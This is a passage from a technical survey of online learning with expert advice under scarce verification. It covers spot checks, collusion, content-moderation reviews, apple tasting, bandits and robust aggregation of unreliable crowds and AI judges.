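The theorem gives no useful bound on the number of checks in the running example, because the term $3\eta T$ alone is 1,413. The actual number can be much lower. Suppose the best advisor is right 95% of the time and the other 15 are right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. A rough calculation that ignores random variation in the weights gives about 480 checks while the best advisor gains weight over the others, and 160 more from the minimum rate. The total of 640 is over budget, but the regret bound is 118 instead of 527.

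Castro and colleagues also simulated the rule over 50,000 rounds with 225 advisors. Each question was a random number between 0 and 1, and each advisor said yes to every number above its own threshold. The right answer was usually yes above 1/2 and no below it, but close to 1/2 it was nearly random. On average over 500 runs, the decision-maker's regret was only slightly higher than when it saw every outcome, though it checked far fewer than 50,000 answers. It needed fewer checks when uncertainty about the right answer fell faster with distance from 1/2.

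Threshold advisors are an especially favourable case, because any two of them disagree only on numbers between their thresholds. Kumar, Abernethy and Saligrama (2022), in *ActiveHedge*, measure this property. For any group of advisors, they divide the number of questions on which the group disagrees by the largest number on which any two members disagree. The highest ratio for any group is the "compactness" of the advice. It is 1 for threshold advisors, because the two most extreme members of a group account for all its disagreement. If each of 16 advisors dissents alone on a separate, equal-sized set of questions, the compactness is 8.

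When the compactness is low, Kumar and colleagues can match the regret of full information with a number of checks proportional to the best advisor's mistakes, apart from logarithmic factors. If the best advisor makes 400 mistakes in 10,000 questions, their regret is of order 33, compared with 833 for 400 random checks, leaving out constants in both cases. However, the decision-maker must see all the advice in advance and move a few questions forward to check them early. Malicious advisors could also raise the compactness, and so the number of checks, by taking turns to dissent alone.

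*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) finds a similar saving for a system that learns which expert should handle each case. If some available rule makes no errors, the system needs only about $\sqrt T$ expert queries, whereas standard training queries every expert on every case.

Checking where advisors disagree can also help when the budget is tiny. *Budgeted Online Active Learning with Expert Advice and Episodic Priors* (Goebel, Solow and colleagues, 2025) studies vineyards that can afford only two to five laboratory measurements per season of how much cold their vines can survive. The method divides the season into equal parts and takes one measurement in each, on a day when the weighted forecasts differ widely by the standards of past weather. This gave better predictions than evenly spaced measurements. The method uses ordinary exponential weights, without dividing losses by a checking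 probability, and has no guarantee against adversaries. That is reasonable for forecasting models but would be risky with advisors who have a stake in the result.

### Collusion and foresight

Suppose a malicious advisor learns that the decision-maker checks contested questions 75% of the time and one-sided ones 2% of the time. It tells the truth on contested questions and lies on 500 one-sided ones, where accomplices holding most of the weight back its lies. Checks find about ten of these lies. An honest advisor makes 100 mistakes, all on contested questions, and checks find about 75. The malicious advisor therefore looks much better on the raw counts. Dividing each count by the probability of a check gives $10/0.02 = 500$ for the malicious advisor and $75/0.75 = 100$ for the honest one, which match their actual numbers of errors. If the checking rate is constant, this division only rescales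 the learning rate. If the rate varies, the division prevents advisors from gaining, on average, by lying where checks are rare.

Suppose that colluders have earned 99.9% of the weight and start giving the same false answer to every question, while one honest advisor holds the other 0.1% and is always right. Under the rule of Castro and colleagues, the checking probability is about 2%, so the first check comes after about 51 lies on average, with a 5% chance that it takes more than 150. But when the check comes, the rule counts each colluder's mistake about 51 times, which cuts the colluders' weight by roughly 90%. The vote is then less one-sided, so the next check comes sooner.

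On average, the logarithm of the colluders' weight falls as fast as if every outcome were revealed, because a larger penalty exactly offsets the lower chance of a check. The honest advisor's weight equals the colluders' after about 147 questions and 45 checks. With random checks at 5% and the learning rate that gives the bound of 1,053, this would take about 1,300 questions and 66 checks. Checking where opinion is split is therefore faster against this kind of collusion, even though the checks begin at a lower rate.

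The result is much worse if the decision-maker wrongly assumes that one advisor is perfect. Suppose there are nine colluders and seven honest advisors who are right 95% of the time. The colluders tell the truth until checks have caught every honest advisor in one mistake, which takes a few hundred questions. Only colluders are then left on the list. They agree on everything, so the checking probability drops to zero and they can lie on all the remaining questions without being caught.

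Even without that assumption, a regret guarantee doesn't require checking unanimous answers, because regret doesn't rise when all the advisors are wrong together. The exact minimum probability of checking a unanimous vote is zero, and the 1.6% in the table comes from the simpler formula. The 1.6% rate is worth keeping because it produces about 157 checks over 10,000 unanimous questions, enough to expose widespread lying. These checks don't change the advisors' relative weights, so the decision-maker has to look at the results separately or add the imaginary advisors who always give the opposite answer.

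*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) reaches a related conclusion for language models whose answers human experts can review. Even at confidence levels where accepting the model's answer is best, an efficient learner must keep collecting on the order of $\log T$ expert labels. With fewer, it couldn't tell whether review would be better.

Colluders can also exploit a strict budget by using it up early. If advisors split evenly on 500 questions early in the run, the rule of Castro and colleagues spends all 500 checks on them, and the decision-maker learns nothing afterwards. Colluders who stage such splits lose influence, because half the weight is on the wrong answer each time, but honest disagreement over hard questions exhausts the budget just as quickly.

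None of these rules works if advisors can foresee the checks, as polluters can when the monitoring calendar is public. Dividing recorded mistakes by the checking probability doesn't help, because advisors who tell the truth whenever a check is coming have no recorded mistakes.

Colluders can also take advantage of knowing when the budget has run out. If the decision-maker selects exactly 500 questions in advance, even at random, anyone who sees the checks can count them and lie freely after the last one. The decision-maker can keep the checks secret or check slightly less often. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi recommend a probability of

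$$\varepsilon = \frac{m - \sqrt{2m\ln(4/\delta)}}{T},$$

which is 4.3% for 500 checks and $\delta = 0.05$. The decision-maker then makes 434 checks on average and has less than one chance in a thousand of needing more than 500. Their accompanying bound on the actual regret, which holds with 95% probability, is about 8,700 mistakes. That is too loose to be useful here, so with a budget this small the useful guarantees apply only to average regret.

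## Content moderation with a limited number of human reviews

A social media platform has to decide whether to leave up or remove each new post. Large platforms handle billions of posts a day, and Facebook combines automated classifiers with thousands of human reviewers, according to *QUEST* (Makhijani, Gocmen and colleagues, 2021). People can review only a small share of the posts, but the platform can wait for their answer before it acts. Unlike the checks in the previous section, such a review can prevent a mistake as well as reveal it.

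*Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries*, by Russo, Celli and colleagues, calculates how much a limited number of human reviews helps. Four of its eight authors worked at Meta. In the running example, 16 classifiers advise on 10,000 posts, and the platform can send 500 of those posts to reviewers. Suppose for now that the reviewers are always right, and that the platform eventually learns the truth about every post from user reports and appeals.

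### Exponential weights with random reviews

The method adds reviews to exponential weights in the simplest possible way:

1. Before the run, the platform picks $k$ of the $T$ positions in the stream at random.
2. When a post arrives at one of these positions, a reviewer decides what happens to it.
3. The platform decides every other post by exponential weights, as before.
4. After every post, reviewed or not, the platform learns the right answer and updates all the weights.

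The reviews don't affect the weights, because the platform learns every answer anyway. Each post has a probability of $k/T$ of going to a reviewer, and otherwise the platform does exactly what it would have done without reviews. Let $L_0$ be the expected loss of exponential weights alone, and $L^{\min}$ the loss if reviewers decided everything. The expected loss with $k$ reviews is then

$$L_k = \left(1-\frac{k}{T}\right)L_0 + \frac{k}{T}\,L^{\min}.$$

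With yes/no decisions and infallible reviewers, $L^{\min}$ is zero, so 500 reviews prevent 5% of the mistakes. If exponential weights alone would make 450 mistakes, the total falls to about 428.

That is a small change in the total but a large one in the regret. If the best advisor makes 400 mistakes, the regret falls from 50 to 28. To get a bound that holds for any best advisor, Russo and colleagues start from a version of the exponential weights guarantee in which the price of overreacting to mistakes appears as a factor:

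$$L_0 \le \frac{1}{1-\eta}\left(L^* + \frac{\ln N}{\eta}\right).$$

Multiplying by $1-k/T$ and choosing the learning rate $\eta = k/T$ cancels this factor exactly, which leaves

$$L_k - L^* \le \frac{T\ln N}{k}.$$

For the running example, this bound is 55 mistakes, while the same kind of proof gives $\sqrt{T\ln N} \approx 167$ without reviews. The constants in both figures are loose. The sharpest bound so far without reviews was 118, and a similarly careful calculation with 500 reviews gives about 27.

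Ignoring logarithmic factors, regret is on the order of the smaller of $\sqrt T$ and $T/k$. The first 167 reviews don't improve this bound. After that, doubling the number of reviews halves it. If checks are made after the decision instead, halving the bound takes four times as many.

### Why a review helps beyond the post it covers

The reviews help by allowing a higher learning rate. Overreacting to individual mistakes adds roughly $\eta L^*$ to the loss, and random reviews prevent about $(k/T)L^*$ mistakes. At $\eta = k/T$ these amounts cancel, however often the best advisor errs, so the platform can learn faster without extra loss. In the running example, the learning rate rises from 0.017, the best rate for the bound without reviews, to 0.05.

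The table shows the same effect for different best advisors. It uses the sharper bounds and assumes the platform knows roughly how good the best advisor is.

| Best advisor's mistakes | Regret bound without reviews | Regret bound with 500 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26 | 20 |
| 500 | 55 | 28 |
| 2,000 | 108 | 3 |
| 5,000 | 118 | −138 |

The problem is hard only when the best advisor is neither very good nor poor. If the best advisor is very good, exponential weights has little regret to begin with. If it is poor, the reviewers are often right where it would have been wrong, so the platform can even do better than the best advisor.

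This is why the coin-flipping advisors who set the earlier lower limit on regret are no longer a problem. Each review prevents half a mistake on average, so about 180 reviews are enough to cancel the 88 mistakes of regret that these advisors cause. To prove that no method can beat the order of $T/k$, Russo and colleagues had to construct a case in which the available actions nearly always do equally well, so that a review rarely improves on the platform's own choice. With its constant, their lower bound guarantees less than a hundredth of a mistake in the running example, so only its order is informative.

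### When only reviewed posts reveal the truth

A platform may never find out whether it was right about a post that no reviewer saw. The weights can then change only after a review, and each mistake that a review finds counts as $T/k$ mistakes, as with random checks after the decision. The overreaction factor grows accordingly:

$$L_0 \le \frac{1}{1-\eta T/k}\left(L^* + \frac{\ln N}{\eta}\right).$$

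To cancel it against $1-k/T$, the platform has to lower the learning rate to $k^2/T^2$. The regret is then at most

$$\frac{T^2\ln N}{k^2}.$$

With 500 reviews, this is 1,109, slightly worse than the 1,053 that the same kind of proof gives for 500 checks made after acting. The platform can always use the learning rate for ordinary checks instead, so the achievable order is the smaller of $T/\sqrt k$ and $T^2/k^2$. Russo and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this.

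| Number of reviews or checks | Platform learns every answer later | Only the checks reveal answers, after acting | Only the reviews reveal answers, before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 167 | 2,355 | 2,355 |
| 500 | 55 | 1,053 | 1,053 |
| 1,000 | 28 | 745 | 277 |
| 2,000 | 14 | 527 | 69 |

(The last two columns let the number of reviews vary a little around its average. A strict limit roughly doubles the bound for reviews.)

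For $T$ posts, reviewing before acting improves the guarantee only above about $T^{2/3}$ reviews. This threshold is 464 reviews for 10,000 posts, or 518 with the logarithm and constants. The running example is almost exactly at the threshold. For a billion posts, the threshold is about a million reviews, or 200 each for 5,000 reviewers. Below the threshold, reviewing a post before acting still prevents a mistake on that post. If the best advisor makes 400 mistakes and the platform tunes its learning rate to that number, then with 500 reviews the platform is guaranteed to make at most 666 mistakes if it reviews after acting, and at most 633 if it reviews before.

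### What the model leaves out

If human reviewers are wrong on a fraction $r$ of the posts they see, the total number of mistakes becomes $(1-k/T)L_0 + rk$. Reviewers who are right 95% of the time would add 25 mistakes over 500 posts and prevent about 22 of the 450 that exponential weights would make, so the platform would be slightly better off without them. Reviewers this accurate are still useful on posts where the advisors disagree and the platform would often be wrong. Russo and colleagues leave fallible reviewers as an open problem.

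Reviews also take time. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris, 2024) models the queue that forms when posts arrive faster than people can read them. Sending one more post to review delays the others, and the classifiers get the result of each review late. They also learn from an unrepresentative sample, because people review only the posts the system selects. The proposed method weighs the harm from these delays against the mistakes on posts that nobody reviews.

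The proof by Russo and colleagues also assumes that the opponent fixes all the posts and advice in advance. As with checks made after the decision, an opponent who can count the reviews could hold back the worst posts until after the last review.

### When the truth appears after only one of the two answers

A platform can learn from user reports that a post it left up was harmful. It can't learn from them that a removed post was harmless, because users never saw it. If authors rarely appeal, the platform learns the truth only about the posts it leaves up. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long studied this problem in 2000 under the name "apple tasting", since the only way to find out whether an apple is good is to bite it. A spam filter has the same problem, because few people read their spam folder.

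*Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) analyses a rule for the case where one advisor is perfect. The platform leaves a post up whenever at least one remaining advisor recommends doing so. If the post turns out to be harmful, the platform drops everyone who vouched for it. The perfect advisor vouches for every harmless post, so the platform never removes one, even when other advisors wrongly recommend removal. Each mistake eliminates at least one bad advisor, so 16 advisors can cause at most 15 mistakes, however long the run. But a thousand clones could take turns vouching for a harmful post and cause a thousand more mistakes.

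If every advisor errs, the platform has to leave some posts up against the advice. Raman and colleagues adapt exponential weights as follows:

1. The platform computes $s$, the vote share for leaving the post up.
2. It leaves the post up with probability $p = (1-\eta)s + \eta$, so there is always at least a small chance of learning the truth.
3. If it leaves the post up, it multiplies the weight of each advisor who was wrong by $e^{-\eta/p}$. If it removes the post, the weights stay the same.

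With $\eta = \sqrt{\ln N/(2T)}$, expected regret is at most $3\sqrt{T\ln N}$, or 500 in the running example. The learning rate is then 0.012, so the platform leaves up at least 1.2% of posts even when every advisor says they are harmful. A platform with reviewers can avoid leaving up dangerous posts just to learn about them. It sends each post to review with the same 1.2% probability and otherwise follows the vote shares. Reviews reveal the same answers without leaving the post up, so the bound of 500 still holds, and the platform needs about 118 reviews.

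### Apple tasting without randomness

*Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2025) gave the first general method for apple tasting that doesn't rely on chance. Its guarantee holds every time, not just on average, and it uses no random numbers that an opponent might predict.

The version for a perfect advisor gives each advisor a weight of $2^{\eta d}$, where $d$ is the number of times the advisor said "leave up" and was overruled. The platform leaves a post up if the remaining advisors who favour this have a combined weight of at least $N$. If the post proves harmful, the platform drops all the advisors who favoured leaving it up. This reverses the usual direction of exponential weights, because an advisor gains influence each time the platform overrules it. If the perfect advisor made the overruled recommendations, every one of those removals was a mistake, and the growing weight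 ensures that the platform tests this advisor's opinion before it makes too many such mistakes.

Chase and Mehalel prove that this method makes at most on the order of $\sqrt{T\log N}$ mistakes, and that no deterministic rule can do better when there are at least as many advisors as posts. With only 16 advisors the method is a poor choice, because the proof guarantees at most about 1,400 mistakes, while the simple rule makes at most 15.

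Lack of randomness adds many more mistakes when the best advisor errs. If that advisor makes $M^*$ mistakes, the deterministic bound is of order $\sqrt{T(M^*+\log N)}$, whereas the randomised method makes at most $M^* + 3\sqrt{T\ln N}$ mistakes on average. An argument by Chase and Mehalel, applied here to $M^* = 400$ and 10,000 posts, shows why. The opponent divides the run into five stretches of 2,000 posts. In each stretch, a different advisor is the only one who says "leave up", and every post the platform leaves up turns out to be harmful.

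Suppose the platform leaves up 400 posts or fewer in one of the stretches. The opponent can then make every post the platform removed there harmless. The platform is then wrong about all 2,000 posts in the stretch, while the lone advisor is wrong about at most 400. If the platform leaves up more than 400 posts in every stretch, it makes more than 2,000 mistakes on the posts it leaves up alone. Either way, it makes at least 2,000 mistakes, while the randomised method guarantees an average of at most 900. As with weighted majority, the opponent can do this because it can predict what a deterministic rule will do.

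The platform might also have a backlog and be able to choose which posts to handle first. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) studies this choice of order, using the example of a company that decides which job applicants to interview. It replaces the advisors with a set of candidate rules, which may be infinite. If one of the rules is perfect, the number of mistakes over $n$ cases can stay constant, grow at most logarithmically, grow roughly as $\sqrt n$ or grow in proportion to $n$, depending on the set.

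Choosing the order doesn't help if the platform has to find one harmless kind of post among many harmful ones. Suppose a backlog has 100 kinds of post, with 100 near-identical copies of each, and at most one kind is harmless. The platform can make 100 mistakes by leaving up one post of each kind as a test, or by removing every copy of the harmless kind. If no candidate rule is perfect, Devale and colleagues find that regret grows roughly as $\sqrt n$ at best, even when the platform chooses the order.

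### When the platform sees only the result of what it did

Platforms often have more than two options. A platform might leave a post up, add a warning, limit its reach or remove it, but it sees only the result of the option it chose. The same is true in the bandit problems described earlier, where the options are called "arms". If there were only two options and exactly one was right, the platform could infer the result of the other option from the result of the one it chose.

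Auer and colleagues introduced the standard method for bandits with advisors, called EXP4, in 2002. The name stands for exploration, exploitation, exponentiation and experts. In each round, the platform does the following:

1. It adds up the weights of the advisors who recommend each action, which gives the vote shares.
2. It draws an action with probability equal to its vote share, takes it and observes the loss.
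3. It divides this loss by the action's vote share and assigns the result to every advisor who recommended the action. All other advisors get an estimated loss of 0 for the round.
4. It multiplies each advisor's weight by $e^{-\eta}$ raised to the power of the estimated loss.

For example, if all 16 advisors have equal weight and two of them recommend removal, the platform removes the post with probability 1/8. If the removal turns out badly, both advisors get an estimated loss of 8. The other seven times out of eight, the platform leaves the post up and they get 0, so their estimated loss is correct on average.

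The proof follows the one for exponential weights, except that the large estimates make overreaction more costly. If an action has a vote share of $q$, the square of its estimated loss can reach $1/q^2$. The advisors who recommended it hold a share $q$ of the weight, and the platform takes the action with probability $q$, so on average it contributes at most $q \times q \times 1/q^2 = 1$ to the weighted square. Adding this up over $K$ actions gives $K$, as *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) shows in detail. The bound on expected regret is therefore

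$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta KT}{2}.$$

The best learning rate is $\sqrt{2\ln N/(KT)}$, as recommended in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025). It gives a bound of $\sqrt{2KT\ln N}$. With four actions, 16 advisors and 10,000 posts, the bound is 471, four times the 118 for a platform that sees the result of every action.

A platform could ignore that advisors often agree and treat each one as a separate arm, learning only about the advisor it followed. The number of advisors then replaces the number of actions in the bound, which doubles to 942. EXP4 does better because one removal tests every advisor who recommended removal. The difference matters most when there are clones. If 1,000 clones join the 16 advisors, the bound for EXP4 rises to 744, while the bound for separate arms exceeds 10,000, which is too large to guarantee anything.

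These bounds apply to average regret. A variant called EXP4-IX, from *Explore no more* (2015), keeps the actual regret below 1,572 with 95% probability in the same example.

EXP4 is close to the best possible method. *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice* (Chase, Ito and Mehalel, 2025) proves that the lowest achievable regret over $T$ rounds is of order $\sqrt{TK\log(N/K)}$ when the number of advisors, $N$, is at least the number of actions, $K$. The proof uses a hard case in which the advisors form about $K/2$ groups, and each group recommends only its own two actions. Trying an action gives no information about the other groups, so the decision-maker has to search each group separately for the one good advisor. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (Wei, Pal and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that sends prompts to different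 language models, and finds that when checks are also scarce, seeing only the chosen option's result multiplies the regret bound by the square root of the number of options.

Russo and colleagues left open whether reviews before acting still reduce regret so sharply under bandit feedback. Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Armed Bandits With Best-Action Queries*, show that in general they don't. With $k$ reviews, the worst-case regret is still of order $\sqrt{T-k}$, so 500 reviews in 10,000 rounds lower it by only about 2.5%. In their hard case, a random draw decides which of two actions is better in each round. A reviewer can name that action, but the two differ overall in how bad each one is when it is the worse choice, and a platform that follows the reviewer gets no data on that.

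Regret of order $T/k$ is again achievable if the results of different actions are independent of each other and from round to round. Bacchiocchi and colleagues reach it, up to logarithms, by using all the reviews at the start and then running a standard bandit method that ignores what the reviews revealed and learns faster when results vary little. This works because picking the best action in each reviewed round gains a great deal over any fixed action when results vary a lot, and the bandit method has low regret on its own when they vary little. In moderation, however, a post that does harm despite a warning will probably also do harm if the platform only limits its reach, so a platform can't count on independence.

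## Crowds and evaluators in which most members are unreliable

Review sites collect ratings from thousands of strangers, online courses have students grade one another, and AI developers train models on scores from hired evaluators. In each case, few of the many opinions can be checked. Letting the crowd vote works only while the unreliable members are a small enough minority.

### Trimming a dishonest minority

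A few extreme scores can greatly change an average. The standard defences are the median and the trimmed mean, which drops the $k$ highest and $k$ lowest scores and averages the rest. Guo and Kong (2025), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, study when trimming is the best rule for a single yes/no question. In their model, $k$ of the $n$ advisors are malicious, know the right answer, see everyone's reports and collude. The honest advisors are equally accurate, but their mistakes may be correlated in any way. The decision-maker announces a probability of yes, and the loss is the distance between that probability and the right answer (1 for yes, 0 for no). If $x$ advisors say yes, the trimmed mean is 0 when $x \le k$, 1 when $x \ge n-k$, and $(x-k)/(n-2k)$ in between.

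Regret here means the extra loss compared with someone who sees only the honest reports and knows how their mistakes are correlated. Suppose yes and no are equally likely and honest advisors are right 80% of the time. With a malicious share of $\gamma = k/n$, the worst-case regret of the trimmed mean is

$$\frac{0.2\,(1-\gamma)}{1-2\gamma}.$$

For 16 advisors, this is 0.20 with no malicious advisors, 0.23 with two, 0.30 with four and 0.50 with six, which is no better than a coin flip. Ten honest advisors give eight right answers and two wrong ones on average, so adding six malicious advisors splits the answers eight to eight. Beyond that point, the best rule ignores the advisors. An honest majority is not always enough to settle a single question.

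The decision-maker also has to know roughly how many advisors are malicious. By direct calculation, trimming two scores from each end when four advisors are lying raises the worst-case regret from 0.30 to 0.37. In Guo and Kong's test, 100 image classifiers decided whether a picture belonged to a given class, and adversaries always voted against the majority of the honest classifiers. A majority vote and a randomised version of trimming were both right about 96% of the time, compared with 98% for a model trained on all the data.

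Honest judges who share a blind spot can do as much damage as colluders. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) finds that majority voting among language models does not reliably improve on a single judge, because the models tend to be wrong about the same cases. In the paper's statistical model, if each judge is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of 15 is right 99.6% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of judges reaches only 83%.

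### Two worlds with the same reports

If at most half of the crowd is honest, no rule for combining the crowd's reports is reliable. The proof generalizes the earlier example of six advisors against ten, using two worlds that produce the same reports.

Take 16 evaluators in two groups of eight, A and B, and two actions whose values differ by $\Delta$.

- In the first world, action 1 is better. Group A is honest, and the impostors in group B score both actions as honest evaluators would if action 2 were better.
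- In the second world, action 2 is better. Group B is honest, and the impostors in group A score both actions as honest evaluators would if action 1 were better.

Group A favours action 1 and group B favours action 2 in both worlds, with the same random noise. The decision-maker can't tell the worlds apart and so must choose action 1 with the same probability $q$ in both. The expected losses, $(1-q)\Delta$ and $q\Delta$, add up to $\Delta$, so one of them is at least $\Delta/2$. If a share $\mu$ of the $T$ rounds is disputed in this way, the worst-case regret is at least

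$$\frac{\Delta\mu T}{2}.$$

If the honest share $\alpha$ is below one half, groups A and B each make up a share $\alpha$ of the crowd, and everyone else gives the same random scores in both worlds. The argument fails if the decision-maker knows that more than half are honest, because swapping which group is honest would leave the honest evaluators in a minority. The decision-maker's worst case gets worse as the honest share shrinks. For example, if there are four groups of four evaluators and each group vouches for a different action, the decision-maker picks the right action at most a quarter of the time in at least one world.

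Ghasemi and Crowley state a version of this theorem with half the loss, $\Delta\mu T/4$, but their printed proof has a gap. They keep the liars' scores the same in both worlds and change only the honest scores. The two groups then disagree in one world and agree in the other, so the decision-maker can tell the worlds apart. Swapping the two groups' roles between the worlds fixes the proof and doubles the bound.

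More sophisticated statistics don't remove the problem of an unreliable majority. The Dawid–Skene method, a standard tool for crowdsourced labels, estimates each person's reliability from how well they agree with the others. Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, tested it in simulations with different shares of biased evaluators. It worked well when 20% were biased and failed once more than half were.

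Robust methods can still help at that level if the corrupted scores don't imitate honest ones. *RoPoLL* (2026) treats scoring by a panel of AI judges as estimating an average from partly corrupted scores, and tests its method at up to 50% corruption. The method beat an ordinary panel by the widest margins when the corrupted scores were biased and very spread out. Such scores stand out, unlike those of the impostors in the two worlds, who copy the honest group perfectly.

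### Narrowing the crowd to a short list

Impostors can convincingly copy the honest group only if they have as many members. If a quarter of the crowd is honest, at most four separate groups of that size can exist. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) builds on this idea with a method that produces a short list of candidate answers and guarantees that at least one is accurate, an approach known as list-decodable learning. A small set of trusted data is then used to choose among them.

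As with spot checks on several advisors, each check tests all the candidates at once, so the number of checks needed to choose among $m$ candidates grows only with $\log m$. If the right candidate never errs and the others are each wrong on at least 10% of questions, 50 random checks identify the right one among ten with 95% probability, and 94 checks identify it among a thousand with the same probability.

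Conversely, Charikar and colleagues note that if $k$ trusted data points would be enough to learn the answer, a decision-maker without any could draw many random sets of $k$ points from the untrusted data. After about $(1/\alpha)^k$ draws, one set is likely to contain only honest points and so yield the right answer, but the decision-maker can't tell which one without checks.

A short list may contain only a rough answer. For data scattered around an unknown average in $d$ dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, the best error for lists of moderate length is of order $\sqrt{\log(1/\alpha)}$. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, show that a longer list can contain an answer with any desired error $\varepsilon$. The length $L$ has to satisfy

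$$\log L \approx \frac{\log^2(1/\alpha)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

leaving out constants, and about $\log L/\varepsilon^2$ trusted points then choose from the list. Estimating the average from trusted points alone takes about $d/\varepsilon^2$ of them, so the crowd saves checks only if $d$ is larger than $\log L$. With a quarter of the data honest and an error of 0.1, $\log L$ is about 190. The method also needs an amount of untrusted data that grows exponentially with $L$, so for now it shows what is possible in principle.

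### Rating a large collection with a few checks

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, apply the same idea to a manager who wants to find the best items in a large collection. There are $n$ raters and at least as many items. A share $\alpha$ of the raters is reliable, meaning that their ratings match the manager's on average and their errors are independent. The others may collude and know exactly how the reliable raters behave. The manager wants to select a fraction $\beta$ of the items whose average quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, is within $\varepsilon$ of that of the best set of the same size.

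The method has four steps:

1. Each rater rates a random selection of items.
2. A program estimates every rater's full list of favourites, including items that rater never saw.
3. The manager rates a few random items, after all the raters have finished.
4. The program scores each list of favourites against the manager's ratings and averages the best $\alpha n$ lists. It then draws the final set at random, favouring items that appear on many of these lists.

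Step 2 is the hard part because two raters in a large collection will almost never have rated the same item, so the program can't compare them directly. Instead, it arranges the favourites in a table with one row per rater, and looks for the table that best fits the known ratings while keeping the table's nuclear norm below a limit. The nuclear norm is small when many rows are alike. The reliable raters have nearly the same favourites, so the program can use their ratings to fill the gaps in one another's rows.

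The limit must allow about $1/\alpha$ groups as large as the honest one, because the adversaries could make that many copies of the honest group with the items shuffled. The program also gives every rater the same number of favourites. Otherwise, a spammer who praised half the items at random would have more influence than an honest rater who praised only the best tenth.

Steinhardt and colleagues prove that the method works with 99% probability if the number of ratings per rater, $k$, and the number by the manager, $k_0$, are at least of order

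$$k \approx \frac{1}{\beta\alpha^3\varepsilon^4}, \qquad k_0 \approx \frac{\log\frac{1}{\alpha\beta\varepsilon}}{\beta\varepsilon^2}.$$

(If there are more items than raters, $k$ also grows with the ratio of items to raters, since someone has to rate every item.)

$k_0$ doesn't depend on the size of the crowd, because with a quarter of the raters reliable, the manager is in effect choosing among four large clusters, whether the crowd has a hundred members or a million. To estimate a cluster's quality to within $\varepsilon$, the manager has to rate on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ of its favourites. A random item is on a given list of favourites with probability $\beta$, which accounts for the factor $1/\beta$. When $\alpha$ is no larger than $\beta$, every method needs at least on the order of $1/(\beta\varepsilon^2)$ ratings from the manager, so this part of the result is close to the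 best possible.

The raters' workload is much less practical. For $\alpha = 1/4$, $\beta = 1/2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, and leaving out constants, the manager rates about 184 items but each rater must rate 80,000. Steinhardt and colleagues suspect that the raters' number is far from optimal, and the formula they hope for would reduce it to about 139.

Reliable raters may be harsher or more lenient than the manager, as long as they rank the items in roughly the same order. But weaker agreement with the manager means that more ratings are needed. Suppose the manager's ratings are yes or no and each reliable rating matches the manager's with a probability of only 60%. To keep the same final accuracy, $\varepsilon$ must then be a third of what it would be for raters who match the manager on average, which requires at least nine times as many ratings by the manager and 81 times as many by each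 rater.

A community can also do without a manager if its members learn from their own experience. In *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, Christiano (2014) considers users who meet in random pairs and can do each other favours. Someone who receives no benefit can't tell whether the other person cheated or the favour failed. The proposed protocol sets a probability of interacting for each pair and updates it after every result with an online learning method. Honest users do nearly as well as if they had known each other from the start and dealt only with one another, even if most of the community is dishonest. The two-worlds argument doesn't apply because each user's own gains and losses act as checks.

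Christiano's per-user guarantee doesn't depend on the size of the community, but it depends heavily on the honest share, $\alpha$. After $k$ rounds per user, the average honest user's shortfall is at most of order $k^{2/3}/\alpha$. Suppose the giver of a favour loses 1 unit and the recipient gains either 0 or 4, with equal probability. With constants left out, the guarantee becomes better than refusing every favour after about 4,000 rounds per user if half the community is honest, and after about 64 million if a tenth is. Some loss is unavoidable, because honest users must collectively lose at least order $\sqrt k$ per dishonest user to identify them.

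### Checking only where the crowd splits

In the method of Steinhardt and colleagues, the manager rates random items, many of which give little information about whom to trust. They left open whether choosing items based on earlier ratings would reduce the work. *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Awasthi, Blum and colleagues, 2017) shows how much this can help in a related problem, which is to train a classifier on labels from a crowd where a share $\alpha$ of the labelers is perfect and the rest may do anything. When the labelers are clearly split on an example, the method asks a trusted expert for the right label and drops everyone who got it wrong. It needs at most $2/\alpha$ of these expert labels, however much data there is, and if 40% of the labelers are perfect, one is enough.

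The running example shows why so few are needed. Suppose four of the 16 advisors are perfect, and the decision-maker knows this number but not who they are. The perfect advisors always agree, so a side with fewer than four advisors must be wrong. The decision-maker checks only when both sides have at least four, and each check then removes at least four of the 12 imperfect advisors. After at most three checks, only the perfect advisors are left. If the decision-maker follows the majority and checks after acting, it makes at most two mistakes in 10,000 questions, because each mistake removes at least half of the remaining advisors.

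These limits are lower than the 15 checks and four mistakes for a single perfect advisor, because a lone dissenter can no longer force a check. Even if 1,000 clones joined, they could force at most 253 checks, about half the budget.

Perfect advisors are rare, so Awasthi and colleagues also look at how often advisors agree. Suppose good advisors are wrong on at most 2% of questions and bad ones on at least 8%. Two good advisors then disagree on at most 4% of questions, while a good and a bad one disagree on at least 6%. Without checking any answers, the decision-maker can link every pair who disagree on less than 5%, which puts all the good advisors in one group. If good advisors are a majority, their group is the largest. Otherwise, a group of colluders could be just as large, and the decision-maker can only tell the two apart by checking answers.

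These checks should also go to the disputed questions. Suppose one group is wrong on 2% of questions and the other on 8%, each votes as a block, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree on about 10% of questions, and the better group is right in 81% of those disputes. Checking seven disputed questions identifies the better group with 97% probability. It would take about 72 random checks to find seven disputed questions.

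### Evaluators who are honest on some subjects only

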